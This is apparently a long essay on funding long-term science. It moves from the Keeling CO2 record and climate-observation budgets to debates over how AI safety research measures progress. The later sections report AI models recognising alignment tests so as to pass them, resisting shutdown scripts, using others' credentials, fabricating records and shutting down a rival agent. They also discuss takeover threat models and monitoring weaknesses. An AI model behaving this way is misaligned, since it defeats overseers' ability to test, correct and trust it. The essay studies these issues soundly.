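The officials reasonably worried about letting a record that has to last for decades depend on one professor's interests. An agency with a permanent staff might look after it better, and NOAA's own record on Mauna Loa has continued since 1974. But they were wrong to think that the work had become routine. In the early 1970s Keeling's team discovered that the analysers gave different readings for the same concentration of carbon dioxide in air and in the nitrogen mixtures used to calibrate them. The team had to raise the whole record by 2.5 to 4 parts per million, as much as the level normally rose in two or three years. Someone who only wanted to take routine readings might never have looked for the error.

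Sundquist and Keeling also mention the British Antarctic Survey, which started measuring ozone at about the same time as Charles Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide. Its scientists discovered the ozone hole nearly thirty years later, long after a demand for two discoveries a year would have ended the programme.

Peer reviewers repeatedly endorsed Keeling's work, and his steadiest support came from a series of two- or three-year NSF grants. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* concludes that good reviews were easier to get than continuous funding from agencies whose priorities kept changing. It also describes a hypothetical record with one set of measurements every decade or two, which is roughly what Keeling's director had preferred. With such a record, sceptics could have attributed the rise to chance or to a change of equipment.

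Like the yearly bird survey, Keeling's measurements made other research easier to test. In *Influence of Mauna Loa*, he called sustained monitoring indispensable for checking predictions about how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would absorb.

### Mauna Loa and the American cuts

Short grants are still a problem. *Iconic CO2 Time Series at Risk*, written after the financial crisis, warned that three- or four-year grants make long records hard to sustain. The Scripps programme's budget fell from about $700,000 a year to about $350,000 when NSF stopped funding it, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. By May 2025 the programme relied on $2 million from NOAA. Ralph Keeling told San Diego Reader (*Keepers of the curve*) that the sum was "not huge, but it's vital to us".

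The Trump administration has since proposed much larger cuts. Its budget for fiscal 2027 would end funding for several climate monitoring sites, including NOAA's observatory on Mauna Loa, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm*. Scripps and NOAA use separate instruments there so that each can catch the other's errors, and closing the site would threaten both records. UNIAN reports that NOAA has already stopped publishing its monthly climate summaries, and that a non-profit employing former NOAA experts has taken them over.

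NASA faced a similar threat. The administration requested $18.8 billion for the agency in 2026, down from $24.8 billion the year before, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). It requested no money for two orbiting instruments that measure where the Earth's surface releases and absorbs carbon dioxide. NASA told PBS (*Trump moves to end NASA missions measuring carbon dioxide and plant health*) that they were "beyond their prime mission". That is true of any instrument that lasts longer than planned, and the extra years help researchers build a long record. Researchers use data like these to test the kind of falsifiable hypotheses required by the same administration's order on Gold Standard Science.

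NASA officials began planning to shut down carbon monitoring satellites before Congress had approved a budget, and 64 of its members objected that acting early would amount to illegally withholding money, Eos reported in *NASA planning for unauthorized shutdown of carbon monitoring satellites*. Congress then kept NASA's 2026 budget largely intact. But restoring a budget does not bring back people who know how to run an instrument, and the agency had already lost about a fifth of its workforce, according to Tangermann in *Former NASA Employee Issues Desperate Plea to Head of Agency*.

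People can support long records whatever they think about global warming. In *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World*, Revkin recalls a 2017 interview with the physicist Will Happer, who believes that more carbon dioxide is good for the planet. Happer wanted to maintain and improve the measurements, and complained that Congress asks people doing such work, "Aren't you finished yet?" Revkin writes that Congress has reduced the recent cuts but the Keeling programme's budget is still declining. A new foundation is looking for private money.

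### What would better satellites be worth?

Choosing between a satellite and a hospital requires some estimate of what the satellite's data are worth, but people who defend these budgets usually say that the data are priceless. Roger Cooke, a risk expert, and a team of economists and NASA scientists tried to put a price on better data. Their example was CLARREO, a proposed set of very accurate instruments that would also help calibrate other satellites.

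A satellite's readings drift over the years, and scientists can mistake the drift for a change in the climate. After t years of observation, the uncertainty σ in the measured trend is given by

σ² = 12 × (N + C + S) ÷ t³,

where N is the contribution of natural variability, C that of calibration errors and S that of gaps in what the satellite sees from its orbit. For the sunlight that clouds reflect, existing instruments have N = 0.29 and C = 10, while S is close to zero. With CLARREO, N is the same, C falls to 0.23 and S is 0.04. The total drops from 10.29 to 0.56, about 18 times less. Because t is cubed, the time needed to reach a given certainty falls by the cube root of 18, or about 2.6. Scientists could learn in 15 years what would otherwise take them 40.

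*Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) converts the saved time into money. Each calculation starts with a possible value for climate sensitivity, drawn at random. An economic model of the climate then gives the rate of warming if emissions continue as usual. From that rate, the formula gives the year in which each system would make scientists 95% sure that the planet was warming by more than 0.2 degrees a decade. At that point the world switches to whichever of three plans for cutting emissions has the highest expected net benefit. Better instruments bring the switch forward. The value of the information is the resulting reduction in climate damage and in the cost of cutting emissions, averaged over 924 draws.

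The follow-up study repeated the exercise with clouds as the signal instead of temperature. The values below are in trillions of 2008 dollars.

| Discount rate | Governments act on temperature | Governments act on clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 16.7 | 38.8 |
| 3% | 9.0 | 19.9 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The discount rate matters most, as it did for the forty-year payoff in the earlier worked example. Delay matters less. At a 3% discount rate, launching in 2030 instead of 2020 reduces the cloud figure from 19.9 to 14.2. The figure would fall to about 2 if governments waited for a much stronger signal from the clouds before acting.

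Better information can even do harm. If the discount rate is 5% and governments always respond to the warning with the most drastic plan, getting the warning sooner costs the world $1.2 trillion. At that rate, the emissions cuts cost more than the damage they prevent, so starting them later reduces the loss.

The weakest assumption is that governments would wait for a statistical signal and then all respond to it sensibly. Some began cutting emissions without one, and others might ignore it. Cooke and colleagues say they are not predicting what governments will do. Their figures also assume that scientists will have resolved the uncertainty about how air pollution affects the climate. The estimated value is for a complete observing system that does not exist yet. Four of the six authors worked at the NASA centre behind CLARREO.

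Still, the conclusion holds even if governments are unlikely to act as the model assumes. An earlier study by the same team implies that tripling the world's spending on climate observation would cost about $8 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, spending that much every year for ever is equivalent to spending about $280 billion today, or 3% of the $9 trillion benefit. If the data were worthless unless governments acted as assumed, the spending would therefore be worthwhile as long as the chance of their doing so was above about 3%. At a 5% discount rate, the chance would have to be about 15%.

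The studies assumed a launch in 2020, but NASA did not launch CLARREO Pathfinder, a smaller trial version, until 2026. DTU Space's *DTU technology key to new climate mission on the International Space Station* (2026) attributes the delays partly to a queue for rockets. *NASA officials expect fewer Earth science missions in coming years* (Clark, 2017) describes a 2017 budget plan that would have cancelled Pathfinder and three other missions.

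### Sharper models or more of them?

Climate modellers also disagree about how to spend money on models. A global model divides the atmosphere into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide. A thunderstorm is much smaller, so modellers represent storms with formulas partly fitted to observations. With boxes about one kilometre wide, a model can calculate the larger storms directly from the physics. But halving the width of the boxes takes roughly eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many boxes and the model has to advance in time steps half as long. Going from 100 kilometres to one takes about a million times as much.

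Few institutes can afford this alone, so Tim Palmer of Oxford and Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg have argued for an international centre, which Palmer has compared to CERN. They and six other scientists made the case in *Overselling k-scale?* (Bates, Bauer and colleagues, 2022). Present models have errors in simulated rainfall that are larger than the changes they project, and the group thought another round of similar models would not help. They estimated that about €100 million a year in extra staff funding, on top of access to the computers, could deliver kilometre-scale projections by the end of the decade.

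Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had suggested that the benefits were "potentially somewhat oversold". In his reply he welcomed the new models but doubted the comparison with weather forecasting. Finer detail helps forecasters track a particular storm from its current position, but climate modellers want to know how storm statistics will change over decades. Schmidt saw no guarantee that finer detail would improve those projections.

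Julia Slingo, one of the eight, answered that British researchers had already found large changes in extreme weather when they moved from a 12-kilometre regional model to a much finer one. Schmidt looked at the results and thought that only winter rainfall differed substantially.

He also pointed out that a few very detailed runs would not be enough, because modellers need many runs to separate climate change from chance, and different models to see how much the results depend on their assumptions. Oceans and ice sheets can take thousands of simulated years to settle. His institute's model had simulated more than 50,000 years for the latest international comparison. The other side estimated that one of the world's fastest computers could simulate 800 years at kilometre scale in a year of computing, so the same work would take it over sixty years.

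This resembles Kitcher's problem of the chemists, where a group did better when some of them worked on a method other than the favourite. Palmer, Stevens and their colleagues want several kilometre-scale models, not just one. But if the new centre drew money and people away from existing groups, researchers would have fewer independent models for finding where the projections were fragile. Stevens's best reply is that a shared centre would be fairer, because rich countries are already building these models for themselves and the centre would give poorer countries access to the results.

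Schmidt proposed a sensible checkpoint. Modellers could double the carbon dioxide in a kilometre-scale model and see whether extreme weather changes in a distinctly different way than in coarser models. If it doesn't, the finer model's extra cost is hard to justify for projecting extreme weather. If it does, funders will know that the choice of model matters, though not which model is right.

### Models trained on past weather

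AI has made the choice less stark. Models trained on decades of past weather now match or beat the best conventional forecasts for many purposes, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. They are also easy to test, because a ten-day forecast can be checked ten days later and a forecaster can collect hundreds of results in a year.

Success at forecasting does not show that a model can project the climate of 2100, because a much warmer world will contain conditions absent from the model's training data. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and their colleagues published in 2024, combines conventional physics with machine learning. When given sea temperatures, it reproduced several recent decades of climate well, but its developers found that it did not extend to substantially warmer climates.

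Researchers can make the test harder by training a model only on cooler decades and checking it against recent ones. This is worth doing, but the 2020s are only about a degree warmer than the 1980s, and the world could warm by considerably more than that before 2100. Researchers can also train an AI model on the output of a kilometre-scale model, then run it thousands of times with far less computing power, which would partly answer Schmidt's objection about the number of runs. But the AI model would reproduce any errors in how the original represents clouds, so somebody would still have to pay for the satellites that could reveal them.

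## How AI safety researchers measure progress, and what the measures miss

The goal of AI safety researchers is alignment, which means AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. They worry most about systems more capable than any that exist, but they can experiment only on the models they have. They therefore pick a proxy task, a concrete problem on which success counts as evidence of progress towards the real goal. Climate scientists do something similar when they train a model on cooler decades and check it on recent ones to judge how well it will predict a much hotter future.

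AI safety researchers can often learn within weeks whether a method works on a current model, so a funder who wants early tests will find plenty. But the funder needs to know how well those results predict whether the method will work on later models, and researchers disagree about this.

### Why a leading team gave up on full understanding

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and people cannot read those numbers as they would ordinary code. Many interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up this aim.

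Some AI safety researchers were disappointed by how little ambitious work, including their own, had achieved. Their techniques also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Models had meanwhile begun to deceive people and resist being shut down, so researchers could now study this behaviour directly.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. It then looks for a task on a current model, and the researchers ask whether they would believe they had made progress towards the North Star if they succeeded at it. If not, they choose another task.

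Nanda and colleagues think one acceptable measure of progress is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Success would be evidence that people can identify a model's goals without being told them. But a small part of the game's training data was obviously suspicious, so players could win by searching the documents cleverly. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal.

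Nanda and colleagues also want their work to pay off within about ten years. Their researchers may follow their curiosity, usually for about two weeks, but should then find a task that confirms what they think they have learned or consciously decide to go on. This checkpoint comes much earlier than any in the grant programmes described above, though a two-week experiment on a model also costs much less than a laboratory. Where the best available task is very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for better models, so testability can determine whether they study a problem at all. Their example is detecting deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. They call this problem extremely important, but they know too little about what such models will look like to study it productively.

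Even a good result on one model may not carry over to another. One team investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down during a set of maths problems. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another research group, Palisade, later gave the same instruction to some of OpenAI's Codex models, which still occasionally resisted shutdown.

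### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

Much of the case for proxy tasks comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. A network represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, its activations. Each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list as a sum of a few of them:

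x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and almost all of the f's are zero. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the city of Paris or a sarcastic tone.

Researchers score an autoencoder on how few patterns it uses and how much information it loses. To measure the loss, they can replace the model's activations with the ones the autoencoder rebuilds and see how much the model's prediction error rises. Suppose the error is normally 2, rises to 10 if researchers delete the activations, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt ones. The autoencoder has then recovered (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2), or 95%, of what the activations contributed.

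Researchers found designs that improved scores of this kind, but Nanda and colleagues could not tell how useful the improvements were. A perfect score would have been wonderful but seemed out of reach, and nobody knew whether people could do anything with a score of 97% that they couldn't do with 95%.

The team learned more by testing autoencoders on tasks. They had expected the dictionary's patterns to make better classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as dangerous and safe requests. If each pattern had a clear meaning, a classifier built from a few of them should work well on data unlike its training examples. It generally did not. Autoencoders also did poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget something. But they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals inside a model that mark whether it knows facts about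 a particular person. The team concluded that the technique was useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

A rule that funders should support only verifiable research would not have prevented this, because anyone could recompute the autoencoder scores, and they were improving. But no one had shown how the scores related to safety. The tasks are not conclusive either, because a technique can fail at one use and succeed at another. Nanda and colleagues mention a study in which autoencoders seemed better at spotting personal information, though not when the data were all in English.

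### When Claude recognised the test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran the model through its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues say this happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, not because it had become perfectly aligned.

A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey then tried to suppress this recognition. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that went with thinking "this is a test", then subtracted it while the model worked. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

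The 0% was uninformative. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate *m* when it does not. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is (1 − *a*) × *m*. When *a* is 100%, the measured rate is zero whatever *m* is. If the intervention reduced *a* to 50%, a measured rate of 8% would imply that *m* is 16%.

Lindsey's team only partly suppressed the recognition, so 8% may be too low. It could also be too high if the direction the team subtracted included something that restrains bad behaviour, because removing that would have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they think it is important to check.

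People who favour measurable research can point out that experimenters found the fault in their own test and partly corrected it before the model's release. Theorists can reply that people had predicted this fault for years before any model clearly showed it, and that a fall to exactly zero was easy to notice. If the rate had slipped from 8% to 5% because the model recognised somewhat more of the tests, Anthropic might have reported an improvement.

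### Do test results match behaviour in ordinary use?

Since then, OpenAI has compared some of its test results with how its models behave when people use them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which cites tests of its GPT-6.2 models, acknowledges that the company must rely on proxies because it cannot put a model in every possible situation. In one study, its researchers found that models that frequently reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests.

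That is the reverse of what happened with Sonnet 4.5, and it surprised OpenAI. Researchers therefore can't correct for test recognition simply by assuming that a model is worse than its score. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model takes the test to measure. A model that treats a test as a measure of whether it finishes a job might ignore a warning it would otherwise follow.

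The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models with better scores also tended to behave better in use. They can therefore help a funder choose between two training methods, which mainly requires knowing which is better. The scores are a much less reliable guide to how often a model will misbehave, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

OpenAI is trying to make its tests more realistic. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, although inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures that its fixed tests would miss. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

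But models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. He may be right, but the scores alone cannot show this.

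Some measures mislead even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who needed to be told where to find help. This score would not pass Nanda and colleagues' test of a good proxy, because a developer would learn almost nothing from a perfect result about whether the model was safe for someone in a crisis.

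Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on companies' alignment tests. Goodhart's law usually concerns people who adjust their behaviour to a measure, but here the models being measured can adjust too.

### What METR could and could not conclude

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic tried to combine its measurements into a single argument about danger. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Anthropic admits that models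 may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment, several copies of Claude competed in a shared workspace, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shut down a rival.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

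METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged that the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

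If METR is right about the methods, a reassuring result should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high. An assessment like Anthropic's would report low risk 95% of the time if the risk really was low and, because it misses so much, 70% of the time if the risk was high. After a report of low risk, the chance that the risk is high is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 15.6%.

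The numbers are invented, but the problem is the one string theorists have with their failed search for alternatives.

The argument from limited abilities is easier to check. A model that repeatedly fails at a task probably cannot do it, unless it is hiding the ability. But this evidence becomes outdated as models improve. METR relied partly on the same argument when it assessed the weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much fuller access to Anthropic's data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

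Current methods therefore seem better at showing what a model cannot do than what it would choose not to do. People who want to fund deeper work on alignment can reasonably argue that evidence about a model's choices is what will matter later.

### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives much the same reason for continuing to pursue full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares behavioural tests to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, a tool for looking inside the program as it runs. Behavioural tests may not distinguish a well-aligned model from one that is only pretending to be. People who know why an alignment method works also have a better chance of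 predicting whether it will still work on a very different system.

Gao agrees that a field needs regular feedback from experiments, and thinks ambitious interpretability has it. Researchers can write down what they think makes part of a network active, predict its activations from that description alone, and substitute the predictions for the real values. If the network performs as well as before, the description has captured what matters. They can also disable everything outside the circuit, the small set of parts thought to produce a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures, so researchers use weaker measures and try to work upwards.

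They have made progress by those weaker measures. A well-known 2022 paper explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Researchers also still have a very long way to go. AlgZoo, a collection published in January 2026, offered them models that nobody had interpreted, although each had fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with many billions in leading language models.

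Gao and Nanda both want experiments but disagree about which results count as progress. A perfect score on Gao's strictest measures would surely pass the test of a good proxy. Partial scores have the same weakness as the autoencoder scores, since nobody knows what a safety team could do with an explanation that accounted for 60% of a behaviour. Gao points out that researchers made AI more capable very quickly without perfect measures. But those researchers could learn from customers whether a new model was more useful, and customers can't judge whether a network is better understood.

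One commenter under Gao's essay doubted that anyone could fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. They still wanted ambitious interpretability in the research portfolio, because its findings seemed more likely to apply to future systems that differ greatly from present ones. Another commenter argued that practical methods are limited. If developers find a sign of deception inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, they may only have taught it to hide the sign.

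Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several." They do not ask anyone to stop pursuing it, and say only that the next researcher to enter the field should probably do something more practical. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying different methods, and as with Kitcher's chemists, that variety may help the field.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects mainly to how Nanda and colleagues choose their work, and less to how they measure it. In a comment under their post, he argues that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will help. His examples are Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten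 years.

This is Flexner's and Polanyi's argument about unpredictable discoveries, and it also relies only on successes. Newton could check his ideas against the planets and Darwin could check his against animals, so the comparison supports research without a plan better than it supports research without observations.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks several current methods, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand. Ngo accepts that such methods might work but thinks that relying on them means relying on luck, and that they can also do harm. Ngo would prefer principled science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether it had succeeded. Shah answers that almost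 any approach could backfire, including scientific ones, and expects incremental work to reduce the risk substantially on balance.

The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If ordinary methods have a fair chance of being enough, each improvement is worth paying for. If all of those methods are likely to fail once models become much more capable, a funder should support deeper research even when it is unlikely to succeed. Funders can't easily determine which of these is true from proxy tasks on current models.

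Another commenter raised a problem specific to AI safety. Curiosity drove much of the early progress in AI, which helped create the danger that safety researchers now worry about. Funding theorists to follow their interests could therefore do harm as well as waste money.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the rarer, larger successes, and they would like some of the field to do it. But they suspect the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

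### How a field could drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, believes that researchers drift in the opposite direction. He argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of them are victims of the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers who each get a few months of support. Alice works on how to make an AI system report what it really knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people use to check on it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves into policy work. If she had stayed,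 she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing and stopped paying her. Bob has modest but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep supporting him.

Nobody in the story can easily measure whether Bob's work makes catastrophe less likely, but everyone can see that he has produced something. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 60% of the first group leave but only 10% of the second. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. About 92% of the remaining researchers now work on easy problems, as Bob does, although none of them decided that easy problems matter more.

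Wentworth describes other pressures in the same direction. He argues that the head of an AI company who consults two safety experts will tend to adopt the views of the one whose advice is easier to reconcile with building AI quickly. A third newcomer, Carol, notices the central difficulty in Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and switches to something easier before consciously deciding to. She then justifies the switch, for example by saying that partial progress is still useful. Wentworth also blames recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He says these clubs attract fairly typical science students, but the hard problems need people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He would recruit physicists and keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

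The story of Alice and Bob is convincing partly because each funder makes a sensible decision with the evidence available. It also fits the earlier calculation about checkpoints, where a test that most good programmes fail is worse than having no test. But Wentworth notes that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so the mechanism cannot show that researchers are working on the wrong problems. Wentworth assumes that they are and links to arguments made elsewhere. The account of Carol is weaker because any reason she gives for her choice can count as another rationalisation, so it is hard to see what she could say that would count against the theory.

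A funder who accepts the story of Alice and Bob can still use checkpoints. Alice came to understand why her problem is hard. If her funders had asked her to write that down, other specialists could have checked her reasoning, and the next person might have started where she stopped. Funding well-argued accounts of failure would remove some of Bob's advantage.

### Is theory the easier place to search?

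Some readers of Wentworth's essay replied that he was wrong about which research people choose because it is easy. One called theoretical work on idealised AI agents "a castle in the clouds". Some theorists had assumed unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between a system's decision-making and the world around it, neither of which real neural networks have. The commenter thought that theory attracts newcomers because it is fun to speculate about, while experiments involve drudgery. He or she also thought the field's greatest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models.

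Another commenter asked why physicists seem to do well on hard problems. They may be unusually able, but in most of physics they can also run experiments that expose a wrong theory. Where they can't, the commenter wrote, the result is string theory, with beautiful mathematics and endless argument over whether to keep funding it. Alignment theory could be in the same position, with precise mathematics about simplified models that omit the details that matter. The commenter admitted that this was somewhat unfair and did not fully endorse all of it.

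The comparison fits in one respect. A theorist who proved a new theorem every year would look much like Bob to a funder, whether or not the theory was on the right track. Wentworth's mechanism favours researchers who have results to show, whether those are proofs or experiments.

A third reply defends some of the theory. Suppose researchers want to tell from a model's activations whether it is deceiving them. They may find a pattern that is active when the model deceives someone, but the same pattern might be active when the model is only thinking about another person's lie. To tell the two apart, they need a clearer idea of what deception inside a network would consist of. More data about the pattern is not enough to give them that idea, and until they have it, they cannot design a proxy task whose success would be good evidence that they can detect deception.

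## Theory about AI systems not yet built, and how funders weigh it

Even a good test for deception in today's models might not work on a far more capable model, because that model could do things no earlier one could. Some alignment theorists conclude that developers will have to rely on theory at the point where a mistake would do the most harm. The gravity theorists don't have this problem, because nobody will be hurt if their theory fails its first test.

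### Why the first attempt might have to work

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), by Nate Soares, a longtime leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a future AI system that can do scientific research by itself. If the system could use its inventions to overpower everyone else, it would have an option that no system had during training. Its developers can test it beforehand by trying to fool it into thinking it has that option. But Soares argues that they need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether the test resembles the real situation. They find out whether the theory is right only when the option is real, and by then they may be unable to correct a mistake.

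Soares compares this to choosing a dictator. A country might first make Bob the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away, so if he behaves well, the country learns little about what he would do with an army.

Another of his examples is Newton's mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but would mislead anyone sending a probe to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small, such as the slight error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit.

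The Newton example is a problem for theorists too, because a very good theory failed. Soares accepts this. He thinks nobody is close to an adequate theory of how AI systems think, and he would rather people stopped building more powerful ones and looked for another route, such as copying human minds into computers. His argument gives funders a reason to distrust tests on weaker systems, but they also need a reason to think theory would improve the odds of success. A small improvement might be enough. A $100 million programme that raised the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth its cost if success were worth more than $100 billion.

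In the same essay, Soares says he expects officials to be unable to tell real solutions from fake ones while the science is so immature. So a funder who agrees that theory is necessary could still pay for the wrong theory.

### Can developers go one step at a time?

The usual reply is that each new model will be only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can test it, fix what goes wrong and use it to help supervise the next. The dangerous first attempt would then be a small extension of something that already worked.

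A commenter on Soares's essay cites the Wright brothers in support of this. They flew one glider after another, found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, and collected their own. They quickly worked out how to steer once they had a glider good enough to practise on. This is a fair example of how engineers learn, but learning this way requires that someone survives each failure and can try again.

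Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), doubts the steps will stay small. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, and that all the present data comes from before it. He and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were already debating this in about 2018. Amodei thought developers could train a model on good behaviour, make it larger, and expect the good behaviour to carry over.

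Irving's distrust comes partly from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. The team had trained it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they then trained it to write poems, it readily wrote horrible racist ones. Someone who favours small steps could cite the same story in support of that approach, since the team noticed the fault and the stakes were low.

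Irving also rejects an argument that his interviewer attributed to Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher who defended incremental work against Ngo. According to this argument, models should not be expected to learn to attempt a world takeover, because developers mostly train them on tasks that would take a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for it to be a useful strategy. Irving answers that a plan lasting years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, and that a model good enough at noticing and correcting its errors could carry them out in sequence.

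### What evidence would separate the two views

Much of the evidence that developers will collect in the next few years cannot settle whether change will be gradual or there will be a sudden break past human level. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely, and alignment methods then work on five more models below that level. The methods could work well until a break, so this result might be 80% likely if change is gradual and 70% likely if a break is coming. The person's estimate of the chance of gradual change would then rise only from 50% to 53%.

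A better test would use abilities in which models have already overtaken people. Researchers could take a method of supervising a model's mathematics and measure how often it caught false proofs when the model was weaker than its human supervisor. They could use those results to predict how well the method would work on stronger models, then check the predictions with software that verifies proofs. If the share of false proofs caught fell smoothly and predictably as models improved, that would favour going step by step, while a sudden collapse would favour Irving. Some of the disagreement would remain, because no safe experiment can give a model a real chance to seize power.

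Theorists can study some situations that researchers cannot produce with current models. When today's models debate each other, they lose accuracy after a few exchanges, whereas people can argue usefully for hours. Nobody can yet run a long debate between superhuman systems, but Irving points out that a theorist can write down a mathematical model of one and look for ways the debate could go wrong. The mathematical model may be wrong, which is why funders have found this kind of work hard to judge.

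### How a foundation judged MIRI

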